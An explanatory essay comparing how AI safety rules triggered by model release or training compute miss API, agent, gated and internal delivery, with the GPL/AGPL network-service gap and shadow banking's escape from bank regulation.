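# AI rules triggered by model release, and the delivery methods they miss

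## What triggers an AI rule, and how models reach users

AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to test them, document them, limit their misuse and report serious accidents. Many of these duties begin only when the company publishes the model, sells access to it, or trains it with more than a set amount of computation. The event or fact that starts a legal duty is the rule's *trigger*. But a company can put one model to work in several different ways, and lawmakers may have had only one of them in mind when they chose the trigger.

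A model that is good at finding security flaws in software could reach users in any of five ways, called *delivery models*, and its skill would be the same in each. Whoever holds the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run and alter it. The developer could post the weights online for anyone to download, which would make it an *open-weight model*. It could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests through an *API*, an interface for other people's software. Another firm could use that API to build an agent by adding software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps without changing the weights. The developer could also limit access to twelve chosen partners (a *gated release*) or use the model only among its own staff (*internal deployment*).

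| Delivery model | Who holds the weights | Who can alter or withdraw the model | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Anyone who takes a copy | Each holder can alter a copy; nobody can withdraw them all | The model itself, but little of how people use it |
| API | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts for it | The developer | The model's answers and whatever the developer publishes |
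| Agent | As for the API; the agent's maker holds only the wrapper | The developer for the model, the agent's maker for tools and instructions | The finished product, sometimes without knowing which model is underneath |
| Twelve partners | The developer or its cloud host | The developer, partner by partner | What the developer and the partners choose to tell |
| Own staff | The developer | The developer | Almost nothing, unless the company reports it |

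Publishing weights is the only step here that a developer cannot reverse. Websites that host the files can remove them, which is enough to stop casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The host of a closed model can push a fix to every user at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer who publishes weights gives up the power to decide who gets access, to monitor use and to roll the model back. They add that the largest open-weight models take a lot of hardware and expertise to run. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for it, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A small hospital could download the files but lack the hardware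 to run them.

A developer that keeps a model's weights can cut off access to it. Customers of the American developer Anthropic lost access to its Claude Mythos 5 for a time in 2026, and the company restored it for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls on the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a successor, describes this history and says that Mythos 5.2 and another product, Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted, and by default the company keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. This matters for anyone drafting a rule, because the same weights can be delivered in two ways at once.

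The example of the twelve partners closely resembles a real case. In April 2026 Anthropic opened an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that wanted to find the flaws in their software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch members, including Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They reached the model through Anthropic's API or through cloud services. Amazon's cloud restricted access to customers on an allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). A gated release can therefore technically be an API offered to very few customers.

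A developer's staff may use a less restricted version of a model than any customer sees. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. They reserve the term "internal deployment" for systems available only within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that limit and prefers "unreleased models" for systems available only internally. The wider definition fits the legal problem better, because a public launch does not change a model's permissions on the company's own servers.

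### Perimeters, and why release became the usual trigger

A trigger determines when a duty starts. A *perimeter* separates the activities or firms that a set of rules covers from those it does not. Financial regulators often use the term. HM Treasury (2026), the British finance ministry, uses it for the financial activities that a firm needs authorisation to carry out. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, gave an AI example in March 2026. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot how to invest is not receiving regulated advice and has no recourse to the financial ombudsman, but a language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the perimeter. Both services could use the same underlying model. A company can also be inside a perimeter for years without owing a particular duty, because the trigger for that duty has not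 occurred.

Lawmakers had understandable reasons to choose release as the trigger. Outsiders can see a launch, and it prompts complaints from users, tests by researchers, press coverage and comparisons by competitors. Kwon and Casper contrast this with internal use, which produces none of these signals. A launch also has a date, so a regulator can check whether the safety report came before it. Product-safety law already works this way. In the European Union, duties attach when a company places a product on the market, that is, first makes it available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Deli-Vidács (2024) explains in *The Blue Guide*, a set of slides for the European Commission, that this happens only once for each individual product. The product has to meet the requirements in force on that day.

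Kwon and Casper argue that AI law inherited its assumptions from this tradition: that development ends before deployment begins, that harm comes from use outside the company, and that duties should therefore begin at market entry. They plausibly infer this from how the laws are structured. The assumptions suit a product like a toaster, which isn't put to use until it leaves the factory, but an AI model can do months of work for its maker before anyone outside has heard of it. Product law has a small version of the same problem. Under long-standing EU guidance, goods that a manufacturer makes for its own use do not count as placed on the market. However, the law firm Cooley (2022) noted that the 2022 edition's example of products supplied to a manufacturer's own employees seems to contradict this.

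The release date itself can be unclear because developers now release models in steps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reproduces a disclosure in which Google describes starting with internal tests, then admitting trusted outside testers, then a small share of its users. Kimi K3 was available as a hosted service from its announcement in July 2026, and its weights followed eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts 264 days between the announcement of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and the release of the weights of its largest version. A duty that begins "on release" could therefore begin on any of several days unless the rule specifies one.

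### Training compute

Some rules are triggered by a quantity rather than an event. One such quantity is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications, and 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. *Thomson* (2026), a project on the further training of existing models, puts its larger model at about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of those chips would take about eight days to perform 10^25 FLOP and about eighty days to perform 10^26.

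The common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Above 10^25, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26. The government later revoked the order, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard level for extra scrutiny. The same paper explains that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after launch. Compute serves as a proxy because a company can estimate it before training starts. A high threshold also exempts nearly all developers, since only a few companies can afford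 such training runs, and only once or twice a year.

A compute threshold is useful where delivery methods keep changing, because it covers a model trained past the line whether the company publishes it, rents it out or tells nobody. In practice this advantage shrinks, because a law can use the threshold to select models but use release to determine when obligations begin. In the EU, the threshold helps decide which models belong to the most capable class, but according to Kwon and Casper, the code of practice that accompanies the Act ties the detailed report on such a model to placing it on the market. Regulators also depend on the developer's own figures, since, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking them. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the European nor the American threshold covers the computation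 a model uses while answering, which can make up for a good deal of training.

### Three ways a trigger misses

The simplest failure is a *missing event*, in which the function continues but the event named in the rule does not occur. For example, a law might require a safety test before a developer publishes weights. A developer that offers the model only through an API publishes no weights, so it doesn't have to run the test, yet its customers can do much of what they could do with a download. Whether this is a gap depends on the harm that the law was meant to prevent. If legislators feared that strangers would strip out the safeguards and share the altered copy, the law is right not to apply, because the API removes most of that danger. But the law has a gap if it was meant to stop people from using the model to break into hospital computers, since they could still try to do that through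 the API.

With a *wrong carrier*, the triggering event occurs and the developer meets its obligations, but the capability reaches users through another party or artefact. Suppose a company launches a large model and tests it as the law requires. A second company then trains a smaller student model on the large model's answers (*distillation*), or builds an agent that gives the tested model a web browser and a set of passwords. People use the student or the agent, but the safety report describes only the original model, and no one may have broken a rule. Modifying an open-weight model creates the same problem. Tse and colleagues point out that once one person has made a version without safeguards, others can spread it to many users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be responsible for a model that someone else has altered for harmful purposes.

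A *late event* involves the right model but happens long after the risk began. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Developers spend part of this time on safety testing, which a regulator would want, so a shorter gap is not clearly better. But the model may also be doing real work, with access to code, security controls and training infrastructure, and its weights could be stolen before launch. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can move from experiment to everyday reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

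If a company never releases a model, a rule that depends on release is never triggered for that model. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the release is delayed or will never happen.

### Avoidance and drift

A product can move outside a rule by design or by accident. Doing so by design is *avoidance*, which includes *regulatory arbitrage*, or restructuring an activity so that lighter rules apply while its economic effect stays the same. In *drift*, a company changes its product for ordinary reasons and the change happens to take it outside the rule. The FCA lists examples of both: fraudsters who exploit gaps in the perimeter, and new kinds of pension scheme that may test the legal definitions as the market evolves.

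A claim of avoidance needs some sign that the rule influenced the company, such as a change of form soon after the rule arrived, a cluster of models just under a threshold, a product that differs between countries with and without the rule, or internal documents. A claim of drift instead needs a reason for the change that would have applied without the rule, ideally one that predates it.

The dates favour drift as an explanation of where the main AI delivery models came from. In February 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and observed that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed. The American executive order was still months away and the EU AI Act was a draft. Anthropic said it limited Mythos Preview because of the danger of cyberattacks. A company's account of its own motives is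 weak evidence, but Anthropic did hold the model back from general sale and commit up to $100 million in usage credits to those it admitted.

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. Participants thought that secrecy could speed up a company's own research. One added that releasing the largest models is uneconomical and exposes them to distillation. These commercial motives would exist even without AI laws.

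Companies may still try to avoid the rules as they take effect. Kwon and Casper expect companies to structure their activities to keep the advantages of internal models under regulation, but this is a forecast based on incentives, and confirming it would require the kind of evidence described above. The difference between avoidance and ordinary business decisions matters to drafters because a clause against arrangements whose purpose is to escape a duty can cover avoidance, but not a company that changed its product to save money.

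## Copyleft licences and software run as a network service

About twenty years before AI legislators did, free-software authors faced the problem of a rule whose triggering event might never happen. Their rule was the GNU General Public License (GPL), published by the Free Software Foundation (FSF). The programmer Richard Stallman founded the FSF, an American charity, in 1985 to defend people's freedom to study, change and share the programs they use. The GPL is a *copyleft* licence, which means that anyone who passes on the software must offer its source code, the text that programmers read and edit, on the same terms. The most relevant version dates from 1991. Within about ten years, companies were letting people use programs through a website without passing on the software.

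### A duty that begins with a copy

Copyright law stops people from copying, changing or distributing a program without the author's permission. The GPL gives everyone that permission, on conditions. Under the 1991 version, anyone who distributes the program in executable form must supply the source code or a written offer of it. Anyone who distributes a modified version must license all of it under the GPL. Activities other than copying, changing and distributing the program are outside the licence's scope, and "the act of running the Program is not restricted". People who change the program for their own use can keep their changes private.

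Suppose a company takes a GPL program for organising photographs, spends a year improving its search function and sells the result on a disc. The sale distributes a copy, so every buyer can have the source code of the improved version and may give it to a competitor. Now suppose the company puts the same improved program on its own server and charges people to use it through a browser. Customers upload their pictures and get web pages back. The pages are the program's output, which the licence covers only if the output itself contains a work based on the program. Nobody has received the program, so the company owes nobody its source code. (If some of the GPL code runs in the customer's browser, the server does send out a copy of that part, and the duty applies to it.)

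In the early 2000s, people called firms that worked this way application service providers, and the gap became known as the "ASP loophole". Firms seem to have moved to hosting more for practical reasons than to avoid copyleft obligations. Hosted programs are easier to update and charge for, and companies that had written all their own code, and so had no such obligations, also moved to the web.

Google was the usual example. Two lawyers at the firm Willkie wrote in May 2008 that Google had built a multi-billion-dollar business on GPL code without having to share its most significant improvements. They were openly hostile to the FSF, and they didn't show what Google was holding back. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, reported in its post *AGPL* (2009) that Google had published patches for the MySQL database and contributed 965 changes to the Linux kernel over a run of versions, fewer than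 IBM, Novell or Red Hat but more than HP. Nobody outside Google could say how much it had kept to itself, but it was sharing some improvements though no licence forced it to.

### The Affero clause of 2002

Henry Poole, a technology entrepreneur, raised the problem with Stallman when they met in Amsterdam in 2000. Poole then founded Affero, whose online service let members of internet communities reward each other with feedback and charitable donations. Affero's partners would run its software over a network, so the ordinary GPL would not require them to share their changes. Poole wanted a licence that would "weld the virtual door open", he said in the FSF's announcement, reproduced in Linux Today's *FSF Announces Support of the Affero GPL, First Copyleft License for Web* (2002).

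Bradley Kuhn, who worked at the FSF, came up with the fix. Kuhn (2007), in *stet and AGPLv3*, recalls an all-day meeting with Stallman and the foundation's lawyer, Eben Moglen, in January 2002, and a telephone call with Moglen a few days later. The GPL already barred people who modified an interactive program from removing its copyright and warranty notices. Kuhn proposed also barring them from removing a program's ability to give users its own source code. He had in mind the quine, an old programmers' puzzle in which a program has to print its own source.

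Affero published the new licence in March 2002 with the FSF's permission. Its extra clause, 2(d), applied to programs meant to interact with users over a network, but only if the version a person received already let users request the source code. Anyone who modified such a program had to keep that feature and let users of the modified version request its source for "immediate transmission by HTTP", the protocol that carries web pages.

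Two days after the announcement, Cavalier (2002), in *Affero GPL. Big loophole?*, complained that the clause required operators to offer an opportunity to request the source but did not require them to send it. His message included a few lines of code that acknowledged the user's request, declined it and wished the user a nice day. A judge might well have been unpersuaded, since an opportunity to request the source has little value if the operator can always refuse, but clearer wording would have avoided the argument.

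### Clause 7(b)4, and why the foundation dropped it

The FSF said in 2002 that it was considering the Affero provision for the next GPL. The second public draft of that version, from July 2006, included a weaker form of the provision. *The changes between GPLv2 and draft 2 of GPLv3*, from the FSF's European sister organisation, FSFE, reproduces the wording. Clause 7(b)4 let authors require, for their own code, that users of a modified network program be able to get its source "through the same network session". The GPL itself would not impose this duty, so it would apply only where an author had added it.

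Almost nobody liked the clause, and the foundation explained why in a March 2007 document, which Kuhn (2014) later copied into a tutorial on the licence. The foundation had expected many commercial users to oppose a compulsory network duty, but it was surprised that they also opposed an optional one. Some critics wrongly believed that a condition on one part of a program would spread to the rest. Others feared that authors would invent many slightly different conditions, each with commercial consequences that a company's lawyers would have to work out.

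Developers who wanted a network duty also disliked the clause. Smith (2007), writing for the FSF in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, counted himself among them. He asked what would happen if someone adapted a program to a protocol like DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses and which isn't designed to deliver files. Many of them wanted the GPL itself to include the duty for every program, but the FSF thought that "too drastic".

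It decided that no rewording would satisfy both groups, and removed 7(b)4. It promised a separate licence with a network duty instead, and added permission to combine code under that licence with GPLv3 code. Smith listed as one advantage that people who wanted to avoid the duty could "just blacklist the AGPL". The Willkie lawyers thought this was what was wrong with the plan. They reported that Google had refused to let projects on its code-hosting site use the new licence, citing the licence's "very little market share".

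They also suspected that the FSF gave way because it needed Google and other powerful companies to support the rest of GPLv3. That motive is a guess, and according to FSFE's *FSF releases GNU Affero GPL addressing SaaS*, most of the software developers who commented also strongly opposed putting the requirement in GPLv3.

Under the 1991 licence, an author could have argued that running a program for the public was a way of distributing it. The final GPLv3 of June 2007 explicitly excluded such use. It replaced "distribute" with "convey", which covers anything that enables other people to make or receive copies. *GNU General Public License version 3* states that "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" is not conveying if no copy changes hands, so the photograph company could now rely on an explicit exemption.

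### Testing section 13 of the AGPL

The separate licence, the GNU Affero General Public License version 3 (AGPLv3), followed in November 2007. It keeps GPLv3's definition of "convey", including its exclusion of network interaction, and adds a second duty with its own trigger. Section 13 of the licence (Free Software Foundation, 2007) applies "if you modify the Program" and requires the modified version to offer its source code, free of charge, to "all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network". Macdonald's *Open Source Licensing in the Networked Era* is therefore wrong to say that AGPLv3 redefines distribution to include interaction over a network.

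The drafters revised the 2002 clause so that the licence no longer depends on HTTP or on whether the original program had a download feature. The source must be available, but any customary way of copying software will do. Hill (2007), who helped devise the new method, says in *Re: Final text of GPL v3* that he and most of those who commented shared the old clause's goal but objected to its barriers to modification. Under the AGPL, the photograph company would have to offer every customer its improved search code.

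Under section 13, a company that runs the program unmodified does not have to offer its visitors the source, however many there are. edA-qa mort-ora-y asked about this on a mailing list the day after the release (*Free Software Foundation Releases GNU Affero General Public License version 3*, 2007). In *Reading AGPL*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell describes a partial remedy, which is for the author to build a link to the source into every page. An operator who deletes the link has modified the program and so has to offer the source. Without such a link, visitors may never find out which program they are using.

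How much the exemption for unmodified programs matters depends on what the licence is for. The preamble describes the aim as getting modified source code back to the community. An unmodified program contains no hidden improvements, so a trigger based on modification suits that aim. The exemption is still a real gap for anyone who thinks that all users should be able to study the software they depend on.

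In Mitchell's next case, a programmer adds a feature to an AGPL blogging program and gives the new version, with its source, to a friend, who uses it for a public blog. The friend can say that he modified nothing, and the programmer doesn't run the blog. This resembles the wrong-carrier problem in AI, because one party has the duty and another provides the service. The AGPL's preamble says that the *operator* of a server has to provide the source, but Mitchell doubts that a court would let it override the more specific wording of section 13.

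A company might also run its modified version only for its own staff. Section 13 covers "all users" and makes no exception for employees, so on a plain reading the staff should get the offer of source code. The company could reply that the licence allows an organisation to be a single licensee, and that its employees use the program on its behalf. Either way, the offer does not extend to outsiders, because they do not use the program. The preamble is about public use on publicly accessible servers, which suggests that the drafters were not much concerned with internal tools.

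The hardest case is when proprietary software sits between users and the AGPL program. Suppose a shop modifies an AGPL database and puts it behind a website that it wrote itself. Customers use the website, which queries the database for them, so they never connect to the database directly. The shop can argue that the database's only user is the website. If it loses that argument, it may still have to offer only the database's source, not the website's. The licence's definition of source code extends to components that the program is "specifically designed to require", and a database doesn't require any particular shop's website. The result could be different if the shop had combined the two so closely that they formed one modified program.

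Mitchell treats services that call each other over HTTP as an open question. An earlier post, *The Great Open Source Shake-Up* (Mitchell, 2019), quotes another lawyer, Kate Downing, who thinks companies can avoid the AGPL's obligations by building layers of this kind or by leaving the code unmodified. Mitchell adds that these weaknesses, once mostly of theoretical interest, had become an open secret.

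The licence could simply have required anyone who uses the program to run a network service to offer its source, which would have dealt with the blogger and with unmodified use. Mitchell suspects that the FSF avoided this on principle. The first of its "four freedoms" is the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and it did not want to encourage the idea that copyright owners can control how people use software. Copyright clearly does give owners control over changes, so the FSF attached the duty to modifying the program.

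### Who adopted it, and MongoDB's wider trigger

Few projects used the AGPL at first. In April 2009, RedMonk found 102,645 projects under the GPL and 110 under the AGPL on Ohloh, a directory of open-source projects, or about 930 to one. Much of that GPL code was older than the AGPL, so the newest versions make a fairer comparison. Ohloh listed 1,189 projects under GPLv3 and 49 under AGPLv3, or about 24 to one. In October 2010, according to a Google Code Search count that Macdonald cites, the GPL and its more permissive sibling, the LGPL, accounted for over 70% of open-source products. The BSD, Apache and MIT licences came next with 4 to 8% each, and the AGPL was not among the leaders. The two counts used different methods, and both are old. Well-known programs such as the social network Mastodon and the monitoring tool Grafana have since adopted the AGPL, but these examples don't show what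 share of projects use it.

RedMonk took the low numbers as a sign that most authors did not feel threatened. It noted that people still received operating systems and browsers as copies, and that much of the software behind the web had permissive licences, which impose no duty to share. Macdonald goes further and calls the AGPL's attempt futile, arguing that most businesses don't want to modify the source and that an open architecture, whose parts other firms can replace, protects them from dependence on a cloud provider. RedMonk and Macdonald question how much the gap mattered, but neither disputes that the GPL's duty to share no longer covered a growing class of software.

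Adoption figures also don't show why people chose the licence. *The Affero GPLv3* (Southern California Linux Expo, 2013), the abstract of a talk by Kuhn, complains that the licence's most common users were for-profit companies engaged in "proprietary relicensing". Such a company publishes its program under the AGPL and sells a different licence to customers who don't want to share their code. For these companies, the network duty serves partly to give customers a reason to pay.

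MongoDB published its widely used database under the AGPL until 2018. A cloud company could rent out the unmodified database and had no obligations under section 13. In October of that year MongoDB switched to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Under the SSPL, anyone who offers the program to third parties as a service, whether or not they have modified it, must publish the source code of the database and of the software they use to run the service, including their management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software. Putting a layer of other software in front of the database is no longer an easy way to avoid the obligation, but purely internal use is still exempt because it involves no third party.

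MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, to approve the SSPL, but withdrew the request when the OSI did not approve it. The OSI later said the SSPL is not an open-source licence because it takes away users' right to use a program in whatever field they choose. Debian and Fedora, two large distributors of free software, refused to carry SSPL programs, saying the licence was meant to discriminate against cloud companies.

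The OSI did not object to network duties as such. It approved the AGPL in March 2008, and its *GNU Affero GPL version 3 and the "ASP loophole"* praised the licence for walking "a firm middle ground". It had also approved the Open Software License, which treats letting outsiders use a program over a network as distribution. The SSPL widened the trigger from modifying the program to offering it as a service, and enlarged the duty from the program's own source code to that of nearly everything around it. The second change probably did more to prevent its approval, because few cloud companies could comply even if they wanted to.

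### Oversight or choice

The abstract of Kuhn's 2013 talk rejects the word "loophole", which implies that somebody made a mistake, and describes network services as an issue that wasn't pertinent in 1991. SCL's *Open Source* likewise notes that earlier versions of the GPL came before the era of the web and online services. The GPL's drafters failed to foresee network services, but they can hardly be blamed for that.

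The other reading is that the licence left private use free on purpose. The 1991 text explicitly puts running the program outside its scope, and every version of the GPL has allowed people to modify a program and use the result without telling anyone. A duty to publish private changes would expose both hobbyists and companies, which is why FSFE described the 2007 dispute as partly about privacy. Moglen also defended the arrangement. The Willkie lawyers quote a speech to Google employees in which he said he saw no sign of a near-term desire to restrict service providers' use of copyleft software. He preferred to appeal to the providers' sense of responsibility.

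Each reading fits a different version of the GPL. In 1991 the drafters chose to protect private use, but they could not have considered a private copy that serves millions of other people. By 2007 the FSF had discussed that case for at least five years, and still excluded it from GPLv3's definition of "convey". Drafters who know about a delivery model can name it to include it, as some AI rules do with the API, or to exclude it, as GPLv3 does.

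### Where the comparison with public law breaks down

A licence gives permission, so it binds only people who need permission. Under section 9 of the AGPL, nobody has to accept the licence just to receive or run a copy. The FSF therefore looked for an act that copyright law already controlled, and the awkward results of section 13 follow largely from that search. A legislature doesn't need such an act, because it can impose a duty directly on anyone who runs a service. American courts have since allowed some developers to enforce the GPL as a contract too, as Mitchell notes, so licences may reach further than the FSF assumed in 2007. Enforcing a licence is still up to the copyright holders, who can't see the code on somebody else's server and have no inspectors to send.

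Software authors choose whether to use the AGPL, and a company that dislikes it can ban AGPL code and write or buy a substitute. The low adoption figures from 2009 are therefore weak evidence of how a service trigger would work in a statute, which would bind companies that would never have volunteered. The dispute over 7(b)4 is a better guide. Commercial users opposed that duty even though it was optional and most programs posed no risk to them, and legislators can expect the same opposition from companies facing a compulsory one.

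Code already published under an older licence also remains available on those terms, because the permissions are irrevocable as long as the user meets the conditions. Many programs are licensed under a particular version "or any later version", but the recipient chooses which, and a company running a website would choose the version without a network duty. Other programs, including the Linux kernel, are under version 2 (1991) alone, and a great many copyright holders would have to agree to change that. Even if the FSF had put the Affero clause into GPLv3, Google could have kept running its modified copies of everything already published under version 2. A legislature, by contrast, can apply a new duty to everyone from a set date, including companies that built their business under the old rule.

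## Shadow banking and the edge of bank regulation

Unlike the Free Software Foundation, bank regulators can bind firms that never agreed to their rules. Even so, a great deal of lending moved beyond their reach before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. This is usually called *shadow banking*, meaning bank-like lending that relies on short-term funding and takes place outside bank regulation.

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Suppose it has made $100 of five-year business loans, using $92 from depositors and $8 from its owners. The depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the bank can't make its borrowers repay early. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once and the bank has to sell loans in a hurry. If it gets less than $92 for them, the last people in the queue lose money. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw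 first, even if the loans are sound.

Governments respond with deposit insurance, which removes most of the reason to run, and with central banks that lend to banks short of cash. Both put public money behind private lending. In return, regulators limit what banks can do, mainly by requiring *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) gives another reason for capital rules. A bank's risks can damage other banks and the wider economy. Its owners don't pay for that damage, so they would borrow more than is good for everyone else.

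In the United States, these rules applied to firms that took deposits. That made sense in the 1930s, after a wave of bank failures, when Congress had just begun to insure deposits. But the danger comes from funding long-term loans with money that its owners can pull out quickly, and deposits are only one kind of such funding.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

The economist Charles Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that any effective financial rule will push business towards firms just outside its perimeter. He set out the steps in an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report he wrote with four co-authors. An effective rule stops a bank from doing something it wanted to do, which usually lowers its return on capital. Firms outside the perimeter can do the same business without that cost, so customers and investors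 move to them. Banks then set up associated firms outside the perimeter to keep the business.

In a crisis, people who have lent to unprotected firms withdraw their cash and move it back to somewhere with public protection. The unprotected firms then have to sell assets at whatever price they can get. The regulatory perimeter therefore encourages growth outside it in good times, which makes the reversal more severe when a crisis comes.

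The argument doesn't apply to all regulation, since some rules raise profits by making customers trust the product more or by keeping competitors out. But where a rule lowers profits, supervisors should expect firms to avoid it, and if they find no avoidance, the rule may have no effect.

Regulators could forbid banks to own or lend to unregulated firms, but Goodhart doubted that this would hold for long. Foreign banks could provide the credit instead, or hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow heavily) could jointly set up something like a bank of their own. He also didn't think governments could credibly leave unregulated firms to fail, because once enough voters have money in a type of firm, they will demand protection for it. Regulating nobody or everybody would remove the perimeter, but he considered both politically unrealistic.

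Under his own modest proposal, supervisors would identify the markets that matter most and the firms whose failure would seriously disrupt them. Those firms could either shrink or accept regulation. He conceded that firms would cluster just below any size limit, and that many small firms making the same bet could cause as much trouble as one large one. The appendix says the approach would make "probably not much" difference, partly because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was already supervising the remaining big investment houses.

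### Interest ceilings and money market funds

From 1933, US law banned interest on current accounts and had the Federal Reserve cap the rates banks paid on savings. Many people blamed the Depression's bank failures on competition for deposits, which had supposedly driven banks into risky investments. For about thirty years the caps hardly mattered. In 1936 a bank could pay up to 2.5% on savings, while the government paid less than 0.25% on its short-term debt, according to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025). By 1966 the government was paying nearly 5%, and banks offered depositors free toasters and umbrellas in place of interest.

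The first *money market fund* opened in 1972. It sold shares to savers and bought short-term debt from governments, banks and large companies. It passed the interest on to the savers, kept the share price at $1 and let them withdraw at any time. From 1974 some funds also let savers write cheques. Money market funds held less than $2 billion in 1974 and $76 billion in 1980, according to the magazine Financial History (2024).

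To a saver, a money market fund with cheque-writing looked much like a bank account. In 1979 a savings bank asked the Justice Department whether this arrangement broke the 1933 ban on taking deposits outside the banking system, and the department said no. Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) recounts that the department called cheque-writing a "formality" and pointed out that investors were shareholders, who bore the risk of the fund's investments and would not rank as creditors if it went bankrupt. Taking deposits triggered bank regulation, and money invested in these funds was not legally a deposit.

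Two years later Paul Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked Congress to regulate fund shares according to how customers used them rather than their legal form. Banks had to keep part of their current-account balances at the Federal Reserve, where they earned no interest. Volcker wanted the same requirement for fund shares that customers used for payments, by cheque, card or other frequent transfers, while shares used only for saving would stay exempt. Fund assets had grown from $60 billion to $120 billion since 1980, when Congress left the funds out of a law on these reserves.

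Volcker thought managers would split each money market fund in two, one that allowed cheques and one that didn't. He welcomed this because it would show him how much of the money people were spending. Managers had already adapted to an earlier rule in 1980, when they "cloned" their funds after the Federal Reserve briefly imposed a special deposit requirement on the funds' growth. Volcker also warned against applying every bank rule to the funds, because markets would invent something else and the subcommittee would soon be holding hearings about that.

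Congress rejected Volcker's proposal and relaxed the rules for banks instead. A 1980 law began to phase out the caps on savings rates, and from 1982 banks could offer a new account that paid market rates. Money market funds had grown up because of the caps, but the business did not return to banks when the caps were lifted, and the funds passed $1 trillion in 1997. However, banks still had to hold reserves, as Volcker had pointed out, and could not pay interest on business current accounts until 2011.

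A fixed price of $1 makes a fund vulnerable to runs. If a fund has 100 shares and its investments fall from $100 to $98, the first 50 shares cashed in still pay out $50. The remaining 50 shares are then worth $48, or 96 cents each. Before 2008, the companies that ran the funds nearly always covered such losses, and only one small fund had failed to repay the full dollar.

In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund lost money on debt from the bankrupt investment bank Lehman Brothers, and its share price fell below $1. Investors withdrew more than $400 billion from funds that held company debt, including many with little or no exposure to Lehman. They put large sums into funds that held only government debt. This fits Goodhart's account of investors moving money to where it is protected, although much of it stayed in money market funds rather than returning to banks. The Treasury offered to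 guarantee fund shares, and the Federal Reserve lent to banks to buy assets from the funds.

### Bank-sponsored conduits

Money market funds needed short-term debt to buy, and banks supplied more of it through *conduits*, separate companies that the banks set up and managed. A conduit bought loans or securities that matured in three to five years, and paid for them by selling *asset-backed commercial paper*, debt secured on those assets that usually fell due within 30 days. It repaid each batch by selling the next. Like a bank, it would be in trouble if its lenders stopped lending.

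Investors bought the commercial paper because a bank usually stood behind it. Under a *credit guarantee*, the bank would repay them whatever happened to the assets, and US regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the assets. Under a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank would repay them as long as the assets had not defaulted. Regulators treated this as help for a conduit that was sound but short of cash. But the contracts usually defined default as a credit rating below investment grade or late payments above a set level, and both measures tend to change slowly. As Acharya and colleagues explain, the commercial paper fell due so quickly that investors could almost always collect from the bank before the assets counted as in default.

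Regulators calculated the capital required for a guarantee by multiplying the size of the commitment by a *conversion factor*, the share of the commitment that counted as a loan. They then multiplied the result by a risk weight, which was 100% for ordinary business loans, and by the minimum capital ratio of 8%. A 2004 rule raised the conversion factor for short-term liquidity guarantees from 0 to 10%.

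| What the bank does with $100 of ordinary loans | Conversion factor | Capital before the 2004 rule | Capital after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds them itself | None needed | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Gives a conduit a credit guarantee | 100% | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Gives a liquidity guarantee for more than a year | 50% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Gives a liquidity guarantee for a year or less | 0%, then 10% | $0.00 | $0.80 |

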